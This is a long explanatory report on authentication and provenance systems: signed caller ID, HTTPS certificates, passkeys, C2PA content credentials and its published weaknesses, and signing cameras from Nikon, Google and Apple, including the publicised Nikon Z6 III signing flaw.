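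An honest attestation would have given the receiving companies some reason to doubt the number, but it would not have helped against a fraudster who calls from their own number. Suppose a fraudster clones a young man's voice, phones his grandmother and says that he has been arrested and is using a borrowed phone. The fraudster's phone company knows its customer and has verified the number, so it correctly gives the call an A. If the grandmother's phone shows a tick for verified calls, it may even reassure her.

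The FCC's *Call Branding FNPRM* (2025) acknowledges that STIR/SHAKEN can reveal a spoofed number but not who is calling, and proposes giving people verified names as well. Telecom Ramblings' *Beyond the Banners* explains that a company marking a call as having A-level attestation would also have to display at least a verified name. The grandmother would then see a stranger's name, which might make her suspicious, though the story about a borrowed phone would explain it.

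Separate rules restrict robocalls that use artificial voices, regardless of the call's attestation. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen these rules for political calls, including those with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). A fraudster would ignore the rules anyway, but calling back on a known number protects both the grandmother and the clerk, even when the incoming call displays the right number and a tick.

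## HTTPS and passkeys: authenticating websites

HTTPS, the secure version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, lets a browser check a website's identity before showing the page and stop the visit if the check fails. It has spread further than DMARC or call signing and now covers nearly every page loaded in Chrome, but it does not stop people from typing passwords into fraudulent sites. Passkeys, a newer login method that works only over HTTPS, replace the password, so the user has none to give away.

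### What a web certificate proves

Suppose the clerk opens northbank.example, the website of the company's bank, on a hotel's Wi-Fi.

1. The bank's server sends its certificate, which ties a public key to northbank.example.
2. The browser checks the signature and the expiry date, and that the authority is on its trust list. It also checks that the certificate names the domain in the address bar.
3. The server signs data from this particular connection with its private key. Anyone can copy the bank's certificate, which is public, but only the bank can make this signature.
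4. The browser and the server agree on secret keys and encrypt everything they exchange from then on.

Someone who controls the hotel's network could send the clerk to a different server, but that server would fail one of these checks, and the browser would show a warning instead of the page.

Most certificates prove only that the applicant controlled the domain. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, gives the applicant's software a random value to place on the website or in the domain's DNS records, then checks that it is there. Let's Encrypt does not check who the applicant is or what the site is for.

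### How HTTPS spread

Before 2015, getting a certificate was usually a complicated manual process, often with a fee, and many site owners saw no need for one, according to slides by Let's Encrypt (2025). The organisation then made certificates free and automatic. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) describes how software on the web server requests, installs and renews them through a protocol that became an internet standard. Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, reached a million a day in September 2018, and was often issuing ten million a day by late 2025, according to figures quoted by Willison (2025). In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) says it now serves more than 700 million websites.

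Over the same period, browser makers and search engines gave site owners reasons to encrypt their pages. Google began ranking HTTPS pages slightly higher in 2014. Browser makers reserved features such as location and camera access for secure pages. In 2017 Chrome began marking unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

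*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has barely grown since. In Firefox, the share was 39% at the start of 2016 and is about 80% today, though Let's Encrypt puts the US figure close to 95%. HTTPS use rose steeply in both browsers and then flattened, and the different levels may be because the browsers have different users.

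Free certificates and pressure from browsers arrived together, so these figures cannot show how much each contributed. Aas claims a leading role for Let's Encrypt but not all the credit. Free certificates and browser pressure probably depended on each other. Chrome could hardly have marked every unencrypted page as insecure while site owners still had to pay for certificates and spend hours on them.

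Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private sites, such as the settings page of a home router. These sites rarely have certificates that browsers trust, because millions of networks reuse addresses like 192.168.0.1 and no single owner can prove control of one. Excluding private sites raises the HTTPS share of Chrome page loads from 95% to 98% on Windows and from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux.

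In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before connecting to a public site without HTTPS. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains why the "Not secure" label was not enough. People often overlook it, and it appears only after the browser has connected. If an unencrypted page immediately redirects to a secure one, the label never appears, even though an attacker can hijack that first connection.

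Chrome could introduce this warning without disrupting most people because few sites now trigger it. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than about three. Chrome also does not repeatedly warn people about an insecure site they visit regularly. In 2015, the same warning would have interrupted people constantly, and they would have learned to click through it.

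### Replacing a weak key in fifteen weeks

Automatic renewal also lets browser makers retire weak cryptography quickly. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use.

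The NSA did not say which systems were affected. Its list of acceptable interim methods omits P-256, an elliptic curve (the mathematical structure that links the private and public keys in many digital signatures). In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) infers that P-256 and other curves of its size are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Nobody has published an attack, and UK officials say there is no immediate threat.

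The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. According to Hurst's *Where else does P-256 live?* (2026), about a quarter of web certificates depend on such a key. More than 99% of these will expire by that date. Renewal is mostly automatic, so few site owners will have to do anything.

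Chrome will still accept P-256 keys that belong to individual websites, at least for now. Just over half of the certificates issued in November contained one, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). An attacker who worked out a website's key could impersonate only the sites that use it, while an authority's key would let them issue a certificate for any site.

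US phone companies would find such a change harder. Of the 19 top-level keys behind signed caller ID, 16 use P-256. Hurst points out that replacing the certificates is not enough, because every company must also update its software to handle a new kind of call token.

### Padlocks and company names

Lookalike domains work on the web as they do in email. A fraudster can register n0rthbank.example, with a zero in place of the o, and get a free certificate for it within minutes. By 2021 the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, was finding HTTPS on more than 80% of phishing sites.

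For years, browsers displayed a padlock on every HTTPS site. It meant the connection was secure, but many people thought it meant the site was honest. In 2019 the FBI warned the public not to trust a site just because it had a padlock. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood exactly what the icon meant.

Extended-validation (EV) certificates were meant to show people who ran a site. The certificate authority checked the applicant's legal identity, and the browser displayed the company's name and country beside the address. A phishing site with an ordinary certificate would have no name there, so the scheme protected visitors only if they noticed the name was missing.

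In a 2007 laboratory study, Collin Jackson and colleagues asked 27 people to judge whether websites were genuine, and found that EV names gave them no significant advantage in spotting phishing. Participants who had read a help page about the browser's security features were more likely to accept both real and fake sites.

In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment on Chrome users that was many orders of magnitude larger than any earlier EV study. Chrome showed company names as usual to the control group but hid them from the treatment group, for whom a genuine bank's page looked as it would with an ordinary certificate. If people relied on the names, those who could not see them should have been more cautious, for example by leaving the site or not entering their details, but most measures of behaviour did not change.

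The experiment removed the clue that a phishing site would lack, without sending anyone to a phishing site. The researchers also changed how the browser highlights parts of the address, but this did not significantly help people detect phishing either.

Better-designed identity notices might help more. In a 2019 test, a prototype with simpler notices seemed to help people distinguish verified sites from others, although some participants distrusted the notices and wrongly believed they could judge a site by its appearance. Even people who read the EV display could mistake one company for another, because companies in different US states can have the same name and the display gave only the country, not the state.

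Chrome and Firefox moved company names out of the address bar in late 2019, and users now have to open a separate panel to see them. Chrome had already dropped the word "Secure" from beside the padlock, and in 2023 it replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon. In slides about their study, Thompson and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a car dashboard, which lights up when the engine needs attention and shows nothing when it is fine.

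### How a passkey works

A passkey is a key pair that a person's device creates for one website. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, introduced the name in 2022. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) describes the two stages of the process.

The clerk first registers a passkey with the bank:

1. The clerk logs in to northbank.example and chooses to create a passkey. The site sends the browser its domain and a challenge, which is a random value.
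2. The clerk's phone or laptop generates a key pair and stores the private key with the domain.
3. The device sends the public key to the bank, which saves it with the clerk's account.

From then on, the clerk can log in with the passkey:

1. The bank sends a new challenge.
2. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the domain it is connected to, and asks the clerk to approve the login with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. This only unlocks the key, and the bank never receives the fingerprint or PIN.
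3. The device signs the challenge together with information about the domain.
4. The bank checks the signature with the saved public key. It also checks that the signature covers the challenge it just sent and the right domain.

The bank uses each challenge only once, so a thief who records the signature cannot use it to log in later. A thief who steals the bank's database gets only public keys, which cannot be used to log in.

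A passkey can stay on one device, such as a USB security key, or sync to the owner's other devices through an encrypted cloud service such as Apple's or Google's. Syncing makes people less likely to lose access to their accounts if they lose a phone.

Many passkeys use the P-256 curve, but each protects only one account, so they are less attractive targets than certificate authorities' keys. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) still describes a hardware key as one of the best defences and recommends planning the replacement of P-256 rather than rushing it. The password manager 1Password added support for post-quantum passkeys in October 2026, according to *1Password rend ses clés d'accès parées pour les attaques post-quantiques* (Belfiore, 2026). Websites must accept the new type before people can use it.

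### One phishing attempt, three ways to log in

Suppose the clerk gets an email about a blocked payment, follows the link to n0rthbank.example, and is certain it is the bank's site. The page looks perfect, and the fraudster's software passes anything the clerk enters to the real bank.

If the bank uses only a password, the fraudster gets it when the clerk types it. The fraudster can log in at once or weeks later, and can try the same password on other sites.

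If the bank also sends a one-time code by text message, the fraudster's software enters the stolen password on the real site, which prompts the bank to send the code. The clerk is expecting a code and types it into the fake page. The software forwards the code to the real site before it expires, which logs the fraudster in. The bank can tell from the code that someone had the clerk's phone, but not which site the clerk was looking at.

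If the bank uses a passkey, the fake page can forward the bank's challenge to the clerk's browser. But the browser is connected to n0rthbank.example, and the clerk has no passkey for that domain. If the page requests the northbank.example passkey instead, the browser blocks the request because the domains do not match. The login fails even though the clerk believes the site is real. The clerk cannot read out or type the private key either, because the device never displays it.

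A passkey protects a clerk's account but doesn't prevent the clerk from being tricked into making a payment. If a forged invoice persuades the clerk to log in to the real bank and send $50,000, the passkey works normally and the money is still lost.

### How many people use passkeys

The number of passkeys has grown quickly. The FIDO Alliance, which exists partly to promote passkeys, estimated in October 2025 that people were using about 3 billion, according to Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025). By May 2026 its estimate was 5 billion (FIDO Alliance, 2026). In its 2026 survey of 11,000 people in ten countries, 75% had enabled at least one passkey. A survey a year earlier found 69%, according to BetaNews' *Research confirms consumers are turning to passkeys to protect their accounts*, but that survey covered only about 1,300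 people in five countries.

People who have a passkey don't always use it to log in. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, reports data from Dashlane, a password manager company. The share of its users with at least one passkey rose from 40% to 57% in a year, and their passkey logins nearly doubled to 2.5 million a month. Yet passkeys accounted for only 28% of logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. People who install a password manager probably care more about security than most, so the shares among all users may be lower.

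Many websites do not offer passkeys. Bhardwaj and Sastry built software to look for passkey support on the 100,000 most popular sites on a March 2025 list, and found it on 11.3% of the sites the software scanned. Support was more common among the top 100 sites (20%) and among banking and financial sites (36.8%). These figures include sites that only let people sign in through a company such as Google, where they can use a passkey. But the software missed about one in eight sites from a list of known adopters, so the count leaves out some sites that offer passkeys.

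People often don't set up a passkey even where one is available. Companies that contributed to the FIDO Alliance's 2025 index, including Amazon, Microsoft and TikTok, reported that on average 93% of their accounts could have a passkey and 36% had one.

Lack of knowledge does not fully explain why people still use passwords. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43% still logged in to work with passwords.

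### The effect on account takeover

Most published figures on passkeys concern convenience. Expert Insights reports that passkeys cut login time by 73%, and that login-related help-desk incidents at companies in the FIDO index fell by 81% in the best case.

The best evidence on account takeover comes from older USB security keys, which use the same domain binding as passkeys. In 2019 Google published a year-long study with researchers at New York University and UC San Diego, which found that a code sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. None of the users who relied solely on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. People who buy a security key are probably more careful than average, which may account for some of the difference.

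Google's results with its own staff involve less self-selection, because the company began requiring every employee to use a security key in early 2017. In 2018 it said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had had a work account phished since then. Google had no comparison group, but a company of that size attracts constant phishing, and more than half of the employees in the San Diego trial clicked on at least one simulated phishing email within eight months.

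These results apply to accounts that require a security key. An account that also accepts a password gives the fraudster another way in. For example, the fraudster could use n0rthbank.example to tell the clerk that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for a password and code. Bhardwaj and Sastry found that sites mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords. Arslan (2026), who writes for a security vendor, similarly reports in *Passkey Attacks* that 68% of organisations deploy passkeys but only 28% have stopped using passwords entirely.

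Few companies have set a date for ending this. LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo Japan, will require its users to have passkeys from spring 2027. Dashlane recommends such deadlines, much as EasyDMARC wants mailbox providers to push domain owners past `p=none`. Both companies would gain from the rules they recommend, but without such rules people can keep using the weaker option.

Passkeys also protect only the login. After the user logs in, the website gives the browser a temporary token so that the user does not have to log in again for every page. Malicious software on the clerk's computer could steal that token and let a thief use the account without the passkey.

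### Lost devices and help desks

Account recovery is the main weakness left once a site stops accepting passwords. People lose phones and forget PINs, so every service needs a way to let them back in without their passkey. If the bank restores access to anyone who can open an emailed link, a thief who controls the clerk's mailbox can take over the bank account too.

Companies often leave account recovery to a help desk. Suppose a company has 6,000 employees and one in 20 loses access each year. The help desk then handles 300 genuine requests a year, more than one per working day, so an impostor's call would not seem unusual. The person who answers has to judge whether the caller is really the employee, although the voice may be cloned and passkeys were supposed to make this kind of judgement unnecessary.

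The help desk can avoid relying on the voice by calling back on the number in the staff directory. This fails if the employee has lost the phone with that number, and is dangerous if a thief has it. In either case, the employee's manager could confirm the request in person. The company could also give each employee a second security key in advance, so that fewer people need the help desk.

Cloud copies of passkeys reduce lockouts too, but they move some of the risk to the account that stores them. If an impostor persuades Apple or Google to restore access to the clerk's cloud account, and gets past any further checks, the impostor may obtain every passkey in it. A provider can make this harder by alerting the owner's other devices and waiting several days before restoring access. The delay gives the owner time to object, but it also locks out an honest customer who has just lost a phone and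 needs to pay a bill.

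## C2PA: signed records of where a file came from

C2PA, the main industry standard for provenance, puts a signed record inside a media file. It is named after the industry group that writes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record is in the file because a photograph is harder to check than a website. A browser is connected to the site's server when it checks a website, but people copy photographs from site to site, and the final viewer may have no connection to whoever took them. The group markets the records to the public as Content Credentials and calls them manifests in its technical documents.

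### How a tool builds a manifest

A manifest has three parts, according to C2PA (2025): assertions, a claim and a signature. A camera, image generator or editing program builds it in this order:

1. The tool writes the assertions, which are statements about the file. The standard defines 20 kinds and allows others. Every manifest needs a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding.
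2. The hard binding is a hash of the file, and it ties the manifest to that file alone. A manifest inside a file cannot contain a hash of itself, so the hash leaves out the bytes where the manifest sits. The tool may leave out other bytes too.
3. The tool writes the claim. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* requires the claim to name the tool and to list a hash of each assertion.
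4. The tool signs the claim with its private key and attaches its certificate.
5. The tool can then ask a time-stamping authority, a trusted online service, for a signed statement that the signature existed at that time.

If someone changes a pixel, the file no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If they change the hard binding to fit, it no longer matches the hash in the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature check fails.

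The timestamp lets a verifier see that the tool signed the file while its certificate was still valid. Without a timestamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires. A camera with no internet connection can't get a timestamp right away, so the standard lets somebody add one later, as long as the certificate has not expired.

### One picture from generator to newspaper

A newspaper's picture editor might ask an AI image generator for a picture of a flooded town to illustrate an article about flood defences. The generator's manifest would list the action "created" and state that AI made the picture. It could also include the prompt.

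The picture editor crops the image in Photoshop. The program checks the generator's manifest, records the result, and keeps that manifest as an ingredient, C2PA's term for earlier material used in the current file. It then creates a new manifest containing a record of the crop and a hash of the cropped file, and signs it.

The newspaper's publishing system shrinks the picture for the website and adds a third manifest, with the action "published". Under C2PA's current rules only tools can sign manifests, so the newspaper puts its name in a separate identity assertion and signs that with its own certificate. The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, keeps a list of verified news publishers that verifiers can use to check those certificates (IPTC, 2026). Being on the list shows that an organisation publishes news but doesn't show that the news is accurate.

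A reader's software can check the last manifest against the file and follow the ingredients back to the generator. It does not have the uncropped picture, so it cannot repeat the check on that version and relies on the result Photoshop recorded.

In practice the newspaper may delete the first two manifests, because earlier records can reveal where a photographer stood or who supplied a picture, and few tools can yet remove only those details. IPTC therefore recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher strips all earlier records and signs a new one containing only what it is willing to vouch for. A source can still prove their identity privately to the newspaper, which signs the public record. However, readers lose the independent history, so if the newspaper's manifest omits the use of AI, nothing else in the file will reveal it.

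### What a screenshot does

If a reader takes a screenshot of the flood picture, the phone creates a new file from the pixels on the screen without copying any of the manifests. The new picture looks the same but has no record that AI made it.

Many websites automatically re-encode pictures, saving them again with different compression, so that pages load faster. If the software discards the manifest, the result is the same as with a screenshot. If it keeps the manifest, the check fails because the picture's bytes have changed and the hash no longer matches. The verifier cannot distinguish this harmless compression from a malicious edit.

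A publisher can set its own systems to keep manifests and sign every resized copy, but it has no control once the picture leaves those systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most upload routes strip the records. IPTC explains that the coalition deliberately made them removable because many tools remove metadata for legitimate reasons.

Publishers can also store a copy of the manifest online. A verifier can find it through a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint, which is a code computed from the picture's appearance. Fingerprints also match near-duplicates, so C2PA recommends that a person confirm the match.

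### The coalition and its trust list

Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to promote provenance technology, and the BBC and Microsoft worked on Project Origin, a similar effort for news. C2PA began in 2021 and drew on both. By July 2026 it had more than 400 members besides its steering committee, which includes Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. That month, C2PA announced that TikTok was joining the committee. Adobe's initiative still publishes free software for reading and writing manifests.

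For years, verifiers relied on an unofficial list of trusted signers. In June 2025 C2PA launched a conformance programme to replace it. A company that wants its camera, editor or verifier certified signs a legal agreement and submits evidence that the product follows the standard. C2PA then adds the product to a public list, and conforming tools can get certificates from authorities on the official trust list. According to Quinn (2025), C2PA planned to freeze the unofficial list on 1 January 2026 but still honour the certificates already on it.

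The current version of the standard, 2.5, came out on 9 October 2026.

### Fifteen images out of 6,845

Very few published pictures carry a manifest. IPTC crawls websites, mostly news sites, and checks the metadata of their images. Its *C2PA content credentials* reports manifests on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, up from 0.09% in the first of four crawls between May and July 2026.

Even those 15 manifests are weak evidence of what newsrooms do. Four came from IPTC's own website, where it signs every picture on its blog. Six were signed with OpenAI's certificate, three with Adobe's and two with Canva's. None of the signers was a news publisher or camera maker, so the news sites in the sample had probably just left in place records that design and AI tools had added. Thirteen of the manifests were valid. One had expired, and one no longer matched its picture, which IPTC says usually happens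 when a delivery network re-encodes the file.

The crawl counts pictures as readers receive them, so it does not show how many had a manifest that some system later removed. Either way, the reader has no manifest to check. IPTC hopes that one day a missing record will be a sign that content might not be trustworthy. Under that rule, readers would have reason to doubt 998 of every 1,000 pictures in this sample.

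Readers who want to check a picture usually have to install something first. Digimarc released a browser extension for this in 2025. The photography site PetaPixel tested it for two weeks and found it mostly useless, which it blamed on the standard's patchy adoption rather than on the software (*Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, 2025).

Cost may also slow adoption by publishers. Websites took up HTTPS when certificates became free and automatic, but a publisher's identity certificate costs hundreds to a few thousand dollars or euros a year. IPTC expects most of the expense to come from fitting the signing software into the newsroom's systems. It lists seven commercial products that publishers can integrate, and knows of only one with ready support for the kind of identity assertion it recommends.

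### Publishers and governments that sign their own output

France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, signs the video of its daily news programme as a single file after the programme ends. The C2PA standard now covers live streams too, but as of July 2026 nobody was using that part outside demonstrations.

Broadcasters have a long chain of equipment to replace. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), reports on a summit that Asian and Pacific broadcasters held in Tokyo in October, with help from the foundation of Japan's public broadcaster NHK. The broadcasters want a record that survives from the camera lens to the viewer's screen. Since 2025, Sony has sold a video camera that signs its footage. Adobe's Premiere can edit the footage and keep the record, but the specialised editing programs that newsrooms use cannot. The station's archive, video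 servers and encoders must also support the record, and Japanese stations cannot yet send it over the air. If each of five systems kept the record 90% of the time, it would reach the viewer only 59% of the time. The article recommends that stations measure how often the record survives their own workflow.

Signed photographs are further along. More of the pictures reaching Japanese broadcasters now carry manifests, and Kodera writes that the system is starting to work for them. The article also cites Ukraine's public broadcaster, which has had to deal with wartime disinformation, as an example of the need to prove that footage is real.

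Some publishers have stopped waiting for the large platforms to help. Angela Pacienza, executive editor of Canada's *Globe and Mail*, told a summit in Toronto that "Big tech is not going to help us", according to IPTC. But a newspaper that signs its pictures still depends on other companies to preserve and display the signed record once a picture leaves its site.

On 6 October 2026 the UK government began a trial of Content Credentials. Government Communications, which coordinates official publicity, said it would attach them to some of its digital content over the following weeks so that the public, journalists and fact-checkers could confirm where the content came from. They have to check a file themselves, for example by loading it into Adobe's free Inspect tool.

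A trial in which the government signs only some of its files helps people check whether a signed file is official. It does little for someone who receives a fake video of a minister, because most of the government's genuine videos are unsigned too. A missing signature would suggest a fake only if the government signed everything and people knew it.

### The 2026 security analysis

In April 2026 researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the NSA and the company Hacker Factor published what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They examined the specifications, tested several verifiers, and built a mathematical model of the core protocols to search for attacks. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, start from the two security claims that the standard makes:

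- Claim integrity: a conforming verifier can detect tampering with the credentials.
- Weak file integrity: a conforming verifier can detect changes to the file, except in the parts that the hash leaves out.

The researchers argue that any provenance system needs three more properties before people can rely on it:

- Timestamp agreement: the signing tool and the verifier agree on the timestamp.
- Validator consistency: conforming verifiers that use the same version and trust lists reach the same verdict.
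- Strong file integrity: a conforming verifier can detect a change to any part of the file.

They concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five.

The timestamp problem arises because a tool signs the manifest before adding the timestamp. The timestamp refers to the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without breaking the signature. A propagandist could take a protest photograph signed in March, have an authority timestamp the same signature in June, and pass the photograph off as one of a June protest. When the researchers changed the date on a test image, C2PA verifiers displayed the new date without noting that it might not be the original.

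Revocation is a more serious weakness because it affects all five goals. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, for privacy reasons. A verifier that does check must ask the certificate authority directly, which can reveal to the authority which signer's files someone is viewing. The standard forbids using published revocation lists, although the researchers point out that these protect privacy better. Some conforming verifiers still accept signatures from keys known to be compromised.

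Verifiers also contradict each other. Adobe's Inspect, the tool the UK government recommends, accepted the signature on an AI image although Nikon had revoked the camera certificate behind it more than six months earlier. Verifieddit, another conforming verifier, called the same signature invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation. Tools could also give conflicting answers about whether AI had generated a picture. These results contradict the earlier claim in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that the conformance programme ensures consistent and predictable behaviour.

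The standard lets a tool leave certain data out of the hash, and therefore unprotected, so that a photographer can later remove details such as the location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out GPS coordinates. The researchers replaced the coordinates in a photograph, and a conforming verifier displayed the false location without detecting the change. They propose handling such removals with additional signatures instead.

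Credentials can also expire within months. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a signed record could become unverifiable before that period ends.

The conformance programme does not catch these problems. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, it certifies products largely on their makers' reports, without examining how the products work or reading their source code. C2PA's description of the programme cites published security requirements for the tools that create manifests, but the researchers found none for verifiers.

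None of these findings lets a forger change the protected pixels of a picture whose signing key is still secret. The researchers criticise how the standard puts its cryptography together, not the underlying cryptography. But they did manage to change the date and location of a picture, which a newspaper or a court usually also wants to know. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

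### What has changed since

Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, incorporate some of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Golaszewski and colleagues revised their full technical study in June, before version 2.5 came out, so their assessment does not cover the current version.

C2PA does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply by early December 2026. In a September 2025 paper, it answered earlier critics and defended the basic design, arguing that certificates of this type have been in use for over 30 years and that PDF files have carried signatures based on them since 2000. It also distinguished the specification from the products that use it, since a tool that implements the standard badly will not work as intended. This answers complaints about faulty software but not the complaint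 about revocation, because a verifier can skip the revocation check and still comply with the standard.

IPTC came closer to a reply in July 2026, when it wrote that recent versions had addressed the issues found in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps. If tools follow this rule, fewer credentials should expire, but a timestamp can still be replaced unless the signed data refers to it. IPTC also cites as reassurance a review by the intelligence agencies of five countries, which is the 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners. However, an NSA employee also co-authored the 2026 analysis.

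### Proving what is genuine

When work on the standard began, many people expected signatures to help expose fakes. Kodera argues that the question now is how to sign what is real. Because viewers can now seldom recognize AI output, they need some positive reason to believe genuine footage.

The new purpose suits the technology better because a broadcaster wants its record to survive and will spend money to preserve it. Someone who wants to deceive has no reason to keep an honest record, and can avoid one by using a generator that does not sign its output or by taking a screenshot.

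Companies have so far deployed C2PA in ways that still fit the old purpose. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all add manifests to pictures their AI tools make. IPTC's crawl found few signed images, and these tools probably made many of them. The manifests are useful for labelling AI pictures whose makers don't mind the label, but they don't help prove that a news photograph is real.

Critics also say that supporters oversell the system. RAND, a US research organisation, has published a commentary called *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. Golaszewski and colleagues say that promotional material and advocates' statements have sometimes overstated what the technology can do, and fear that policymakers will trust it too much as a result.

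C2PA says in its own documents that the standard is no cure-all for misinformation and does not determine whether a record is true. A credential shows only the edits and AI use that the tools recorded. Advice to the public can leave out these limits. The UK government, for example, tells people that they can "instantly check" whether someone edited a file or used AI to generate it.

C2PA labels increase trust in digital news platforms, according to a study of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway cited by IPTC. Overstatement therefore matters more than it would if people ignored the labels, as most ignored company names in the browser's address bar. The added trust would help an honest publisher, but it would also help a forger with a stolen key if nobody checks the key's certificate.

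## Cameras that sign photographs: Nikon, Google and Apple

A provenance record is only as reliable as its first entry, and for a news photograph the camera writes and signs that entry. This signature is the hardest in the chain to protect because the maker puts a private key inside each camera it sells, and a forger can buy a camera and experiment on it at home for months. A bank keeps its website's private key on its own servers, so a thief has to break in to get it.

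Microsoft's 2026 study of signed media concluded that conventional offline cameras need secure hardware to give high-confidence results. One example is a chip that signs data with a private key but never releases the key. Without such a chip, the camera's owner may be able to copy the key to a computer and sign any picture with it.

A forger who cannot copy the key can still try to insert a picture from elsewhere into the camera and have it signed there. Displaying a fake on a screen and photographing it may be even easier.

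### How a Nikon signed a picture it had not taken

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III attach C2PA manifests to photographs. Owners had to request a certificate through the company's online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, and load it onto the camera, according to Nikon. About a week later, a photographer named Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes his method:

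1. He took a memory card holding a picture from a camera without C2PA and put it into a Z6 III that had a certificate.
2. He turned on multiple exposure, a feature that merges two frames into one picture, and chose the foreign picture as the first frame.
3. He took the second frame with the lens cap on, so it was black. He had set the camera to keep the lighter of the two frames at each point, so the black frame changed nothing.
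4. The camera signed the result, which then passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool.

Horshack used an ordinary menu option to get the camera to sign a false picture. The key stayed in the camera, and heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that he did not have to crack the camera's cryptography.

He then did the same with an AI image of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He converted the image to Nikon's raw format and inserted it into a file from a second Z6 III that had no certificate. His other camera signed an exact digital copy of the AI image.

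Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, but this only stopped people from getting new certificates. A camera that already had one kept it until its owner synchronised the camera with Nikon's cloud, so a forger could keep signing photographs by not synchronising.

About two weeks later, Nikon emailed registered customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. Photographs already signed were unharmed, but they could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Someone who had photographed a car crash in those weeks and counted on the signature lost it through no fault of their own.

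Nikon could not reject the forged photographs without also rejecting the genuine ones, because both carried the same kind of signature. Timestamps could not have separated them either, because the Z6 III had the flaw from the first day.

The forged images kept passing verification because, PetaPixel reports, the available tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed, as they should. He asked the developers of one popular tool to run this check by default, and said that Nikon had done everything it could. Adobe's Inspect still missed the revocation months later.

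### Signing by default on the Pixel 10

Google's Pixel 10 also uses C2PA, but it signs photographs by default, with keys held in secure hardware. Signing by default helps because people seldom know in advance which pictures will be important. A passer-by who photographs a crash is unlikely to have registered for a signing service, but a Pixel 10 will have signed the picture anyway.

The Pixel signs a photograph after the phone's software has processed it. In the security paper for its own system, Apple (2026) argues that signing this late is unsafe. An attacker could inject fake pixel data into the connection between the sensor and the rest of the phone, or take over the operating system and change the picture before the phone signs it. Apple makes this criticism of earlier industry systems in general. The researchers who falsified a Pixel photograph's location used a simpler method than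 either of these attacks.

### One photograph through Apple's system

Apple announced Reference Image on 9 September 2026. It works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and only if the owner turns it on. To address the problem of late signing, Apple has the sensor sign the raw pixel data before any other part of the phone can handle it.

The iPhone 18 Pro's camera sensor generates its own key pair in the factory. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the sensor never releases the private key and that Apple certifies only the public one. A factory record also pairs the sensor with the phone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor.

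1. The photographer selects Reference mode. The sensor restarts in a state in which its own firmware cannot modify the pixel data.
2. The phone already holds a recent timestamp from Apple, which it renews every 15 minutes on average. The latest one is from 14:00.
3. The photographer takes the picture at 14:07. The sensor signs the raw pixel data together with the 14:00 timestamp.
4. The Secure Enclave signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom. These cannot alter the pixels.
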